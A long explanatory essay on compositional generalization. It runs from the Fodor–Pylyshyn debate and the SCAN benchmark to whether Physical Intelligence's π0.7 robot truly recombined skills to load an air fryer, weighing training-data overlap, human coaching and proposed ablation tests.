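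Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that the argument, if it worked, would rule out too much, because it would also apply to networks that implement a symbol system. Both sides agreed that such networks are possible and can represent structured thoughts. Chalmers traced the mistake to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, a network with one unit per concept, where switching on "John", "loves" and "the girl" gives the same result whoever loves whom. Most connectionists preferred to represent a concept as a pattern across many units, and that pattern can change with the concept's role. In one network of this type, "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" produced different patterns.

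Chalmers accepted that patterns of this kind make compositional structure possible but do not guarantee it. That makes the dispute an empirical one about what a particular network has learned. Several designers offered networks as proof that they had met the challenge, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether they had.

### The SCAN test

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, designed an experiment that could give a clearer answer. Their dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Each command has exactly one correct translation into a sequence made from six kinds of action. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump, and "jump around right" becomes four rounds of a right turn followed by a jump.

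Lake and Baroni trained recurrent neural networks, then a standard architecture for translation, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. They tried 180 configurations and varied which commands were missing from the training data:

| Commands missing from training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All those that require more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All those that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
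| All those that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The "jump" test comes closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's idea. The training data contained "jump" on its own, along with commands such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left" for the other verbs. The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". About a tenth of all training examples were the single word "jump", but almost none of that practice carried over to the new commands.

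"Turn left" was much easier because other commands also include a left turn. "Walk left", for instance, begins with one, so the networks had learned to produce that action as part of a longer sequence, but they had only produced a jump by itself. Lake and Baroni also compared the networks' internal representations of the commands. "Run" was close to "look" and "walk", but "jump" was not close to anything, so the networks apparently had no basis for treating jumping like walking.

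Lake and Baroni conceded that this might make the test unfair to a network, so they added a few commands that used "jump" in combination. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3% with 8 of these in the training data, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks could generalize, but they improved gradually, whereas a learner who had worked out the rule for "twice" would need no examples of jumping twice. Oddly, one network that had nearly mastered "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

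*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to the SCAN paper, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. In a follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula, Baroni and Lake used only words the networks had seen in many contexts, and held out particular arrangements from training, such as "jump around right". They found considerably more generalization, though it was still not systematic. A network described in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) did substantially better on the original "jump" test than other recurrent networks. The 1.2% result applies to certain small networks trained on one artificial language, so it is poor evidence about a model like π0.7.

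The same type of network can score 99.8% or about 1% on a test of "new combinations", depending on which combinations were left out of its training data. A few examples of the right kind can also make a large difference, so it matters that π0.7's training data contained a handful of air fryer episodes.

### Systematicity, productivity and substitutivity

The SCAN tests with long commands and with "jump" measure different abilities. Hupkes and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, separated five that people associate with compositionality, three of which have clear counterparts in robotics:

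- Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts and rules. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat".
- *Productivity* is the ability to handle sequences longer than any in the training data.
- *Substitutivity* is the ability to respond in the same way when a synonym replaces a word.

The other two categories concern whether a model works out small phrases before large ones, and how readily it applies a rule to exceptions. Researchers still build tests around these categories, as in *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models* (2024) and *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025).

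Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, noted that a model can be productive, in the broad sense of handling new linguistic forms, without being systematically compositional. Neural networks of the time handled new forms well but showed no convincing signs of composing by rule.

Asking a robot to open an appliance it has only ever wiped would test systematicity. Asking it to complete a task with more stages than any in its training data would test productivity. The coached air fryer runs are weak evidence of productivity because the coach divided the task into short steps. Giving the robot a single command was a better test, but in the published video the robot stopped partway.

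Physical Intelligence ran something close to a substitutivity test when it asked robots to rearrange objects on a table. π0.7 and its two predecessors all handled ordinary instructions such as "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did significantly better than the older models on roundabout ones, such as picking up "the object I would use to eat soup". The test also required some knowledge of what spoons are for, so it wasn't purely about synonyms.

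### An exact definition

Systematicity is the closest of the three to what Physical Intelligence means by combining skills. A strict test of it has five ingredients:

```
P              the primitives, or parts
C              all the valid combinations of those parts
T ⊂ C          the combinations in the training data
parts(T) = P   every part occurs somewhere in the training data
U = C \ T      the missing combinations
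```

A model shows compositional generalization, with respect to `P` and `C`, if it trains on `T` and then succeeds on `U`. The difference between its success rates on `T` and `U` indicates how far it falls short. Hupkes and colleagues add that a missing combination must be plausible given the rest of the data, which rules out tests such as asking a robot to open a potato.

Suppose that `P` consists of four verbs and four objects, which gives 16 combinations. A company records a robot doing the twelve tasks marked "train" and tests it on the other four:

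| | drawer | microwave | fridge | air fryer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | train | train | train | **test** |
| close | train | train | **test** | train |
| wipe | train | **test** | train | train |
| load | **test** | train | train | train |

If the robot succeeds in 90% of attempts at the trained tasks and 85% at the ones left out of training, what it learned about opening things evidently carries over to the air fryer. If the rates are 90% and 10%, it has probably learned twelve separate routines.

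The benefit grows with the size of the grid. Twenty verbs and fifty objects make 1,000 combinations, but 50 well-chosen ones can include every verb and object. That minimum would be a poor training set, however. In the small grid, the minimum is four tasks, such as opening the drawer, closing the microwave, wiping the fridge and loading the air fryer. Each verb would then occur with only one object, so a policy could ignore either the verb or the object in every instruction and still make no mistakes in training. The "jump" test corresponds to another difficult case, in which the company has recorded the robot wiping the air fryer but doing nothing else with it.

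*Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models* (Peng, Lu and Peng, 2026) reports a strict test of this type on simulated robots. In the paper's example, the training data always pairs a cube with a rectangular tray and a mug with a circular plate, and the test swaps the pairs. π0.5 succeeded in about 99% of attempts on two sets of trained tasks, but only 35.5% and 46.6% on the corresponding sets of recombined tasks. The older π0 succeeded in only 2% and 16% of attempts on the recombined tasks.

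Peng and colleagues then generated artificial demonstrations of the recombined tasks and trained π0.5 on them, which raised its scores to 88.2% and 95.6%. They describe this as broadening compositional generalization. Under the definition above, though, the demonstrations moved those combinations from `U` to `T`, so the new scores measure how well the model performs tasks it has trained on.

Another comparison used an existing method that steers a model while it runs, by gradually replacing its internal representation of one familiar task with that of another. With this help and no further training, π0 scored 81% and 85%. It evidently had most of the necessary skills already but could not combine them from the instruction alone. A low score on `U` therefore does not prove that a model lacks the skills. A model that scores well with outside help, such as the human coaching given to π0.7, may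 still be unable to combine them on its own.

### Abilities that are easy to confuse with it

A robot that has practised opening drawers at heights of 70 and 90 centimetres may well succeed at 80. This is *interpolation*, because the skill and the object are the same and only a measurement has changed. The boundary between interpolation and composition is blurry. In SCAN's random split, for example, one test command was "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". The whole command was new, but two large pieces of it each appeared 83 times in the training data. Such commands require less generalization than those in SCAN's "jump" split.

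Recognising a new object by name is also different. In RT-2's Taylor Swift demonstration, only the name was new, and the movement was ordinary.

Transfer to a new embodiment is harder to classify. The π0.7 paper lists it separately from "compositional task generalization", but the company's announcement gives both new kitchen appliances and a new robot folding laundry as examples of recombining skills. The announcement's usage is defensible, because laundry folding and the UR5e arms each occur in the training data but never together. Still, combining a familiar task with a familiar robot is different from combining a familiar verb with a familiar object, and success at one doesn't imply success at the other.

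A language model can pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. In the air fryer test, π0.7's prompt contained instructions and, in some runs, pictures of the desired result. It had no example of anyone loading an air fryer, so the model could not have copied the procedure from the prompt.

### What the parts of a movement are

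In SCAN, the primitives are obvious because the commands consist of separate words and the outputs of separate actions. A robot arm moves continuously, and someone has to decide where one part ends and the next begins. Opening an air fryer and loading it could count as a new combination in several ways:

| Primitives | What the robot combines | What a strict test requires of the training data |
|---|---|---|
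| Words | "Open" and "air fryer" | Both terms, but never in the same instruction |
| Subtasks | Opening the fryer and picking up the potato | Both subtasks, but never in the same run |
| Grasps | A certain grip and a straight pull | Both, but never one after the other |
| Motions | Short stretches of arm movement | Every stretch, but never in this order |

Whether a robot's success counts as compositional generalization can depend on how large the primitives are defined to be. If they are very small, almost everything a robot does is a new combination, since any path through the air consists of tiny movements that occurred somewhere in training. If they are as large as "open the air fryer", a model with no recordings of that subtask lacks one of the parts. Its success might be more impressive than recombination, but it would not meet the definition. Physical Intelligence writes of combining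 "skills" but does not specify how large a skill is.

Words are convenient primitives because anyone can list them, but they correspond only loosely to movements. A fridge door swings, a fryer basket slides and the lid of a jar turns, so "open" does not contribute the same motion to each instruction. It could still fit the principle of compositionality if it always means "make the inside accessible" and the object determines how. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar argument about "good". A good book is pleasant to read and a good rest leaves a person refreshed, but they argued that "good" has the same meaning in both, roughly "satisfying whatever interest we take in such things".

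On that reading, a robot might represent the intended result without being able to find the movement that produces it. π0.7's subgoal images fit this description well, because the world model generates an image of the opened fryer and the policy has to find the movement that leads there. The world model may therefore be combining pictures while the policy combines motions, and a single task score cannot measure the two separately.

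In their work on language, Hupkes and colleagues argue that any model that handles a sentence it wasn't trained on must have built its answer from some parts by some rule. They are more interested in whether those are the parts and rules that people had in mind. Nobody has published an analysis that would answer this for π0.7. The model may have a general routine for pulling handles, or it may have learned something that matches no human description of the task.

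### Three levels at which π0.7 could be composing

Compositional generalization at the level of skill and object means that the model applies a familiar action to an object it has not used that way before. The air fryer may be one case, and some shorter tasks are simpler cases. Physical Intelligence found that π0.7 could press the plunger of a French press, wipe headphones with a cloth and spin a desk fan, although the company had not collected robot data for any of these tasks. The robot did not need step-by-step coaching, so the model did any combining itself.

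A second possibility is that the model links familiar steps into a new sequence. This requires planning, such as knowing that the fryer must be open before the potato goes in. In the coached runs, the coach supplied that knowledge but could not do the physical work of starting each step from wherever the previous one left the arms and objects. If most recordings of picking up a vegetable begin with both grippers empty, a robot whose left gripper is still holding the fryer's handle is in an unfamiliar position. π0.7 could therefore deserve credit for joining the steps even when it did not choose their order.

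The model might also combine a skill learned on one robot with the body of another. The strongest evidence for this is the shirt-folding test on the UR5e arms, for which π0.7 had no laundry data. It folded the shirt in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for experienced human operators who were also folding a shirt with those arms for the first time. But it used the vertical grasp that suits those arms instead of the tilted one common in its training data. Because the model replaced that motion rather than reusing it, the result fits the definition better if the reused part is something more abstract than a motion, such as the sequence of folds.

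These are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. A model could be good at applying "wipe" to new objects and very bad at planning a meal. The sweet potato task may have involved all three levels, since some of the closest training data came from a different robot arm. That makes it an attractive demonstration but a poor test of which kind of composition the model can do.

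### How the company uses the term

Physical Intelligence applies the term to tasks for which it did not deliberately collect data. To meet the strict definition, someone would also have to list the primitives and check that each occurs in the training data but the tested combination does not. The company did only some of this for the air fryer. It states that its robot data contained no episodes of the task, and it searched for the closest ones. But it published no list of primitives, and it acknowledges that related skills may appear in the data under another label or incidentally in other tasks.

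In the company's test of varied data, removing the most varied fifth of the robot recordings did much more harm than removing a random fifth. This would be expected if the model builds new behaviours out of many different old ones, but also if the varied data contained more near-copies of the test tasks.

Two of the paper's instruction-following tests come closer to the strict form. One is the microwave-to-fridge task, which reverses a trained task, as in the example of John and the girl. In the training data for the other, the robot put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub for dirty tableware. The test swapped the containers, so training and test together cover all four pairings of item and container. π0.7 did significantly better than its predecessors on both tasks, although it needed subgoal images for the fridge task. The company describes the usual arrangement as a strong bias in its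 data, but this does not confirm that the reverse never occurred.

There is a reasonable case for the looser usage. A strict test requires researchers to control everything the model trains on, which is easier with 13 words than with years of robot recordings, videos of people and a large part of the web. Insisting on such a test would exclude the most capable models from the discussion. Physical Intelligence also argues that "remixing" familiar behaviour is the essence of compositional generalization, so finding related skills in the training data does not count against the claim. In its view, whether a behaviour is truly new or only a new mixture makes little practical difference, because either way users can ask for a task instead of collecting data for it.

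The definition supports part of this argument, since it requires the parts to be in the training data, but it also requires the combination to be absent. If the data contains a close match for the whole task under another name, the model may be recalling a routine rather than building one. A robot that relies on recall will be able to use the next appliance its owner buys only if the data contains a close match for that one too, whereas a robot that can combine "open" with any suitable object should manage without a match.

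## How close the training data came to the task

Physical Intelligence did look for a close match. Its researchers wanted to know where π0.7 had learned what an air fryer is, and after "a lot of searching" they found a few robot recordings that involve one. In its announcement, Physical Intelligence lists:

- an episode from a home, labelled "push the frying basket into the airfryer";
- another episode from a home, labelled "put the basket of the airfryer on the leftmost side of the counter";
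- data from DROID, a public robot dataset, showing a Franka robot arm.

The company describes both home episodes as a robot closing an air fryer. The second label fits that description poorly, because it refers to a basket on the counter, not in the fryer. The label may cover only one segment of the episode, with the robot closing the fryer before or after it.

TechCrunch reported a lower count in an article that BusinessGhana reposted, with only two relevant episodes in the entire training set. In one, a robot pushed an air fryer closed, and in the other, from a public dataset, a robot placed a plastic bottle inside one. The claim that π0.7 had "two examples" probably comes from this article. The counts would be compatible if TechCrunch left out the episode about moving the basket, but TechCrunch does not explain the difference.

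The announcement is the better source because it comes from the company that did the search. It does not give the number of DROID episodes, so we know only that the total is at least three. The Decoder repeats the company's version but attributes it to the technical paper, which contains no count. In the paper, Physical Intelligence writes that its robot data had no episodes of the task itself, "although similar appliances were seen in different contexts in human data and external datasets". Nobody has published the number of human videos that show an air fryer.

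### The clip of the bottle

DROID is a collection of about 76,000 demonstrations. According to *DROID* (2024), 50 people recorded them over 12 months in 52 buildings in North America, Asia and Europe. The recordings total 350 hours, an average of about 17 seconds each. All of them come from the same type of robot, which Hugging Face describes as a Franka Panda arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper.

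The DROID footage in the company's own video shows a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and placing a bottle inside. The Decoder considers this structurally very close to the task that π0.7 supposedly solved by recombining skills. If so, the model may have been recalling a similar example from its training data rather than generalizing.

The objection is stronger than it first appears. An arm with one gripper has to let go of the drawer before it can pick up a bottle, so if the footage comes from a single episode, that episode probably contains three of the four scored steps of the sweet potato task, in the right order. One of the company's home episodes contains the fourth.

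On the other hand, a single clip is a tiny part of the training data. In 2024, Black and colleagues already had 903 million time steps of the company's own recordings for π0, or at least 5,000 hours at 50 steps per second. An average DROID episode would be less than a millionth of that. A model seems unlikely to memorise one such clip well enough to reproduce it on a different robot. But rare examples can have a large effect if they are the right ones, as Lake and Baroni found with "jump".

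### Which parts of the task were new

For most parts of the task, the published information is enough to tell whether there is a known precedent in the robot data.

| Part of the task | Closest known robot recording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an air fryer | Franka arm opening the drawer | Seen, on another robot |
| Picking up a sweet potato | None reported, though the robots had practised peeling zucchini, cucumbers and carrots | Unknown |
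| Placing something in the fryer | Franka arm inserting a bottle | Seen, with another object |
| Closing the fryer | Home episode of pushing the basket in | Seen |
| Using a fryer with the test robot | None reported | Apparently unseen |
| Putting a sweet potato in a fryer | None reported | Apparently unseen |
| Opening the fryer, then placing something inside | Franka clip | Seen, on another robot |
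| All four steps in one run | None, according to the company | Apparently unseen |

"Apparently unseen" means the company did not report a match. The table also leaves out web data and videos of people, either of which could show someone loading a sweet potato into an air fryer.

If each step counts as one part, the result fits the definition of compositional generalization fairly well, because most of the parts are in the training data and the full combination apparently is not. The DROID clip supports the company's claim by supplying one of those parts, the only known example of a robot opening an air fryer. But the clip also contains most of the combination. π0.7 still had to carry out the steps with a different body, handle a potato instead of a bottle, and close the fryer afterwards. That is a considerable achievement for a robot, but a more modest one than working out how to use an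 unfamiliar appliance.

### How different the recordings look

Physical Intelligence says the episodes it found in the training data "look quite different from what the mobile robot actually does". The company takes this as a sign that π0.7 can combine behaviours.

The test robot has two arms with six joints each, and the coach assigned the fryer to one arm and the potato to the other. The Franka arm's joint commands would not work on this robot, so π0.7 cannot have just replayed the clip.

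The model could still have learned from the clip where the handle is, that the drawer slides straight out, and that objects go in from above. The shirt-folding test on the UR5e arms suggests that such knowledge transfers well between robots. If so, a recording of a different robot can be highly relevant. The company's evidence for transfer between robots therefore weakens its argument that the fryer task was new.

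The argument is more convincing for the two home episodes, because closing a fryer is poor preparation for opening one. *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023) describes a robot that attempted 109 household tasks, usually after about 24 demonstrations of each. In two of the homes, it closed the air fryer in all ten attempts. It also opened the fryer every time in one of those homes, but failed every time in the other. A robot can close a drawer with a fairly clumsy push, but it needs a secure grip on the handle to open one.

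A robot can fail a task because its training data lacks one small motion. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) tested policies trained partly on human videos that software had converted into robot episodes. None of the methods could complete an air fryer task on the RB-Y1 robot. The robot had to slide its fingers between the fryer's handle and body before closing its hand, and the data did not contain that motion. The long fingers of one robot hand also tended to push the fryer away, while the shorter fingers of another did not. π0.7 used a simpler gripper, so the comparison is loose, but the result shows that knowing how people open a fryer does not guarantee that a robot can open one.

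### Whether "remixing" can be refuted

The company also argues that "remixing" familiar skills is the essence of compositional generalization. This fits the definition, but if the company accepts any amount of remixing, no search of the training data could count against its claim. The company could call the task new if a search found nothing similar, and could say the model remixed what it had learned even if the search found a recording of almost the entire task.

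The claim becomes testable if someone sets a limit on how much of the task a single recording may contain. One possible rule is that no recording may show two consecutive steps of the test on the same kind of appliance, which the sweet potato task would fail because of the DROID clip. A more lenient rule would exclude only recordings of all four steps, and the task would pass as far as anyone knows. Physical Intelligence did not publish a limit, so readers who disagree about the air fryer may have different limits in mind.

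Results on other tasks are also consistent with the broader claim that π0.7 can remix skills. The company found success rates of 60% to 80% in unfamiliar cases, compared with rates that often exceed 90% for trained tasks. A model that could only repeat whole routines should do much worse on the new tasks, unless the data contained near-copies of most of them. The drop in performance also suggests that the tasks the company calls new were less familiar to the model.

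### Why a search cannot prove absence

Failing to find a relevant recording in a search of the training data does not show that there is none. The company acknowledges that such a recording may have an unexpected label or belong to another task.

Labels are unreliable because people describe the same thing in different ways. The company's home episodes spell "airfryer" as one word, while its test instruction spells it as two, so a text search for one would miss the other. A person might have called the fryer a "black drawer" or described only the object that went into it. DROID has up to three instructions per episode, which improves the odds of finding a match, but all three could omit the appliance's name.

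Task names are even less informative. Black and colleagues divided the company's recordings for π0 into just 68 tasks, each covering many different actions. Their "bussing" task involved clearing away various dishes, cutlery and rubbish. An episode filed under kitchen cleaning could include a robot pushing a fryer basket shut, with nothing in the task name to show it. The only sure way to check would be to watch the recordings, which for DROID alone would take one person almost nine 40-hour weeks.

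The search also probably did not cover everything that shaped the model, because Gemma3 and BAGEL were trained on large amounts of web data before Physical Intelligence adapted them.

Another public dataset shows how easily a count can be incomplete. *MUTEX* (2023) describes 50 real-world tasks, each demonstrated 30 times on a Franka Panda arm. One task is "Open the air fryer and put the bowl with hot dogs in it". LeRobot, an online viewer for robot datasets, displays the detailed instructions for one MUTEX episode: grip the fryer's handle, slide it open, pick up a blue bowl and place it inside. These are the first three steps of the sweet potato task with a different object.

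π0.7 may well have trained on these demonstrations, although the company has not confirmed it. Black and colleagues used a selection of public datasets for π0 that they call "OXE Magic Soup", and they cite the OpenVLA robot model as its source. *OpenVLA* (2024) lists MUTEX as 2.2% of that model's training mixture. *π0.5* also used data from OXE, the larger public collection behind this selection. For π0.7, Physical Intelligence mentions only "open-source robot datasets". If MUTEX was among them, the model had at least 30 more relevant examples than the published counts suggest. The company may have missed them, or it may have found them and considered the DROID clip a closer match.

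The researchers' surprise is weak evidence that the task was new because of the same uncertainty. Ashwin Balakrishna of Physical Intelligence told TechCrunch that he can usually guess what a model can do when he knows its training data well, but that recent results had surprised him. Yet the team had to search at length to find the air fryer episodes, so it evidently did not know everything in the data. Lucy Shi, another researcher there, said it was very hard to track down where the model's knowledge came from.

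### The comparison with language models

The Decoder compares the problem to *data contamination* in language models, which occurs when test questions, or very similar ones, appear in the training data. A model can then answer from memory, so its score no longer shows how well it would handle new questions. Developers can search the training text for long runs of words from the test, but this search may miss paraphrases and translations.

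Contamination is harder to detect in robot data because two recordings of the same task never match exactly. The camera angles, joint positions and objects all differ. Someone has to decide how similar two recordings must be to count as duplicates, and the dispute over the DROID clip is largely about that.

But memorisation is also less useful to a robot than to a language model, which can answer a question correctly by repeating a memorised answer word for word. A robot that repeats a memorised movement will miss the handle if the fryer is a few centimetres further away. Even if π0.7 did learn the task mainly from the DROID clip, it had to adapt what it learned to a different kitchen, fryer and robot. This is a form of generalization, though not necessarily the compositional kind.

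### A test that could settle the question

The most direct way to find out whether the air fryer recordings mattered would be to train π0.7 again without them and repeat the test. Researchers would need to:

1. find every robot episode and human video that shows an air fryer, using image recognition as well as labels;
2. remove them from the training data of π0.7 and of the world model, which could otherwise pass on what it had learned through its subgoal images;
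3. train a second version without a similar number of randomly chosen kitchen recordings, to check whether any change is due to the fryer data in particular;
4. test both versions with the same fryer, instructions and scoring, without telling the operators which version they are using.

Recordings of drawers, ovens and other appliances should stay in the data. If researchers removed those too, a failure would show only that the model lacked the necessary skills, not that it couldn't combine them.

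If both versions did equally well, the fryer recordings would have been unnecessary, and π0.7 could apply what it had learned from other equipment. This would be much stronger evidence of compositional generalization than the original experiment. If the version without fryer data failed to open the drawer while the other succeeded, The Decoder's objection would be largely correct. A smaller drop in performance would mean the recordings helped but were not the only source of the ability.

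Researchers would need about 40 runs with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. At five minutes each, those runs would take less than seven hours of robot time in total, plus the time to reset the kitchen. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take almost 300 runs with each version.

Training two models from scratch, one with the fryer recordings and one without, would take a lot of compute. When Physical Intelligence studied how π0.5's performance depended on the number of homes in its data, it considered repeating the full training for each dataset "prohibitively compute-intensive". Instead, it did the first stage of training without any data from mobile robots, then added recordings from 3 to 104 locations in the second stage. The company could do something similar here by training one model without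 fryer data, making two copies, and including the fryer recordings in the final stage for only one of them. This would not reproduce π0.7's original training exactly, but it would take far less compute.

The π0.5 study also compared a model trained on data from 104 other locations with one trained on data from the test homes. The first did about as well as the second, so adding data from the test homes would have improved it little. The equivalent for the air fryer would be to compare π0.7 with a version trained on demonstrations of loading that fryer, which would show how much worse the robot performs without them.

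Physical Intelligence has trained versions of π0.7 with parts of the data removed, including its most varied robot recordings, but it has not published a version trained without air fryer recordings. Such a version could show whether π0.7 needed those recordings to learn the movements. It would still not test π0.7 on an appliance absent from all its training data, because the web data used to train Gemma3 and BAGEL includes information about air fryers.

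Researchers could avoid this problem by building an appliance for the test, such as a container with an unusual latch, after the training data was complete. No recording or photograph of it could then be in the data. Language model developers do something similar when they write new test questions after a model's training has ended.

The air fryer is becoming less suitable as a test of new skills. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of standard tasks for robots, includes loading a pastry into an air fryer and taking it out again. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a robot learned through trial and error to open a fryer, put a banana inside and close it, and still succeeded after the operator moved and rotated the fryer. As more recordings of robots using air fryers become public, developers will find it harder to keep the task out of their training data.

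## What the human instructions contributed

Recordings of other robots are one possible source of what looked like a new ability. The person coaching the robot is another.

### The objection

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. What makes loading an air fryer a new task is largely which steps to take, and in what order.
2. The coach supplied both.
3. Each command, such as "pick up the sweet potato", was of a familiar kind.
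4. The robot therefore only followed familiar commands, and the coach did the composing.

The second premise is hard to dispute, because the coach chose the steps and decided when to move on to the next one. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, similarly conceded to TechCrunch that you cannot simply tell the model to make toast.

The first premise is weaker. People open a microwave, a fridge or a lidded bin, put something in and close it again. π0.7 had trained on moving food from a fridge to a microwave, so the order of the steps was hardly new. The sliding basket was less familiar. On this view, the coach supplied the order of the steps, which was the most ordinary part of the task.

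But this defence creates a problem for the company, because if the plan is so ordinary, a model that can recombine plans should have carried it over from the microwave to the air fryer without help. π0.7 did not do this in the published run with a single command.

The third premise is only partly true. Robots often pick up vegetables, but opening an air fryer was much less familiar to π0.7. To follow the command to open it, the model had to *ground* the command, or connect its words to a particular handle and a straight pull.

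### What the older models show

The best evidence that grounding is difficult comes from π0.5 and π0.6, which did very badly when the company coached them through the same tasks. A person chose the steps for all three models, so the coach's knowledge of air fryers cannot explain why π0.7 did so much better, and something about the model must have mattered too.

π0.7 may have a general ability to follow instructions. Physical Intelligence also tested it and two predecessors in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. In 14 scenarios, a robot received three to six instructions in a row, in messy rooms where it could have done many other things. π0.7 followed a significantly larger share of the instructions than its predecessors.

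A robot can succeed without using its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained on camera images alone. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that received instructions. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the model could usually infer the task from the image. A potato next to an air fryer might also be a strong hint, but π0.7's results in the messy rooms suggest that it does respond to words.

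The comparison with the older models doesn't show how much the coach added, because there are no scores without one. If the company's staff developed their commands while working with π0.7, the comparison may also have been slightly unfair, because the wording may have suited that model better than the other two.

The objection and the reply are compatible. π0.7 deserves credit for applying "open" to an unfamiliar appliance, and the coach for planning the steps.

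### Measuring the value of one instruction

In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used simulated kitchens to measure how much it helps to name the next step. They tested two policies, one of them a VLA, that succeeded at single steps such as opening a cabinet 79.2% and 86.2% of the time but often stalled on longer tasks. For example, one picked up a mug it was supposed to heat and then made no progress.

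The researchers collected 500 such moments. They restored the simulator to each one and let the same policy continue, either with the original task instruction or with the correct next step. With the original instruction, 97% of the continuations got no further within 320 time steps. Naming the next step made the policies 4.6 times as likely to complete it.

The gain was only 10.5 percentage points, which implies that the share of continuations in which the robot completed the step rose from about 3% to about 13%. In the remaining 87% or so, the robot still didn't complete the step in the time allowed, even with the correct instruction. Tao and colleagues conclude that a stalled policy has the skill and lacks only the next step, but their figures support this for a minority of stalls.

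Two further conditions make this experiment more informative than the air fryer experiment. In one, paraphrasing the original instruction made almost no difference. In the other, naming the wrong step reduced the success rate for the whole task. The policies evidently benefited from the content of the correct instruction rather than from receiving a new one.

Physical Intelligence could run the same conditions with π0.7. If a coach who only rephrased "load a sweet potato into the air fryer" helped as much as one who named the steps, π0.7 would not have needed the coach to supply a plan. The results from the simulated kitchens don't settle this, because those policies had trained on the long tasks as well as the single steps.

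### From 5% to 95% in half an hour

Researchers at the company told TechCrunch about an early air fryer test in which the robot succeeded 5% of the time. They spent about half an hour rewording the instructions, and the success rate rose to 95%. Neither the company's paper nor its announcement describes this test.

One interpretation is that the rewording revealed an ability the model already had. The rewording changed none of the model's parameters, and a sentence about a handle cannot specify the thousands of joint commands needed to pull out a basket, so those commands must have come from the model.

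The robotics company Generalist makes a similar argument about its model, GEN-1.5. Li (2026) reports in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* that a person performs a task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, with a pair of hand-held grippers, and the robot then attempts it with the objects in new positions. Such a short demonstration can show a robot what to do but can't teach it how to grip. Generalist compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it almost knows.

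The other interpretation is that the researchers fitted the instructions to the test. If they had tried ten wordings five times each, and the robot's true success rate was 50% with all of them, there would be a 27% chance that the robot succeeded all five times with at least one wording. Such luck could make a good wording look better than it is, though it would be very unlikely to explain a rise from 5% to 95%.

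Even without luck, the researchers might have fitted the instructions to the test by finding a phrase that works for one air fryer in one kitchen, perhaps because it resembles a label in the training data. To find out, they would have to try the same wording on other appliances.

The figures may be rough. The company says its long kitchen tasks take up to five minutes, so half an hour would have allowed only about six full-length attempts, and measuring a 95% success rate takes about 20. The loading runs may have been much shorter, or the team may have measured the final rate later.

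What the improvement means also depends on what the researchers changed. If they replaced a vague command with a clearer one, the improvement shows how sensitive the model is to language. If they split one command into several, they took over some of the planning, so the improvement partly measures their contribution.

Even if users had to spend half an hour rewording the instructions for each new appliance, that would be much quicker than recording hours of demonstrations, but they would still be doing part of the work.

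### Help from generated pictures

In some runs, π0.7 also had outside help from the world model, which supplied subgoal images based partly on what it had learned from the web.

These pictures were critical when the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, but not in every task. On short new tasks, such as wiping headphones, Physical Intelligence found that π0.7 did about equally well with and without them. In the coached kitchen tasks, π0.7 did far better than the older models even without the pictures.

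The coached runs without pictures are better evidence that π0.7 recombines its own skills, although which network contains the knowledge makes little difference to someone who wants a working robot. The pictures also don't answer the objection about planning, because the world model needs a command before it can generate a picture of the result.

### From coach to high-level policy

Dividing a robot's software into a planner that chooses steps in words and a controller that carries them out is an older idea. Three earlier systems divided the work in different ways:

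- In SayCan (2022), a language model rated how useful each skill on a fixed list would be, a second model estimated the robot's chance of success at it, and a controller performed the skill with the best combined score.
- In "Yell At Your Robot" (2024), a high-level policy gave short verbal instructions to a low-level one, and a person could interrupt with corrections that later served as training data for the high-level policy.
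- In Hi Robot (2025), a vision-language model turned open-ended requests and feedback into simple commands, and a VLA turned those commands into movement.

The sceptic's argument fits SayCan well. Its controller could perform only skills from the list, so any new combination had to come from the planner. π0.7 accepts free-text commands, including ones that name an action it has not practised, so the controller has more to work out.

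The company's coaching method closely resembles the one in "Yell At Your Robot", whose first author, Lucy Shi, also worked on π0.7. While a person coaches the robot, the system can record the camera images and the current instruction. The company then fine-tunes a high-level policy to predict the next instruction from the robot's observations, the overall task and the instructions so far.

The third input makes it easy to learn a script. In the company's example, if the last instruction was "open the air fryer", the next is always "pick up the sweet potato", so a policy could get the order right from the text alone. A well-timed script would be enough to match the coached robot's score.

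A script is most likely to fail when something unexpected happens. In a 2026 podcast interview, Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, Levine described a robot that washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away. It should have washed the plate again. Levine said that decisions like this are replacing basic motor skills as the main difficulty.

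Levine also explained why verbal coaching has become useful only recently. Correcting a robot's choice of step by speaking to it is easier than operating its arms, but it works only if the robot can already perform the step. If the robot fails at the movement itself, a person still has to take over the controls.

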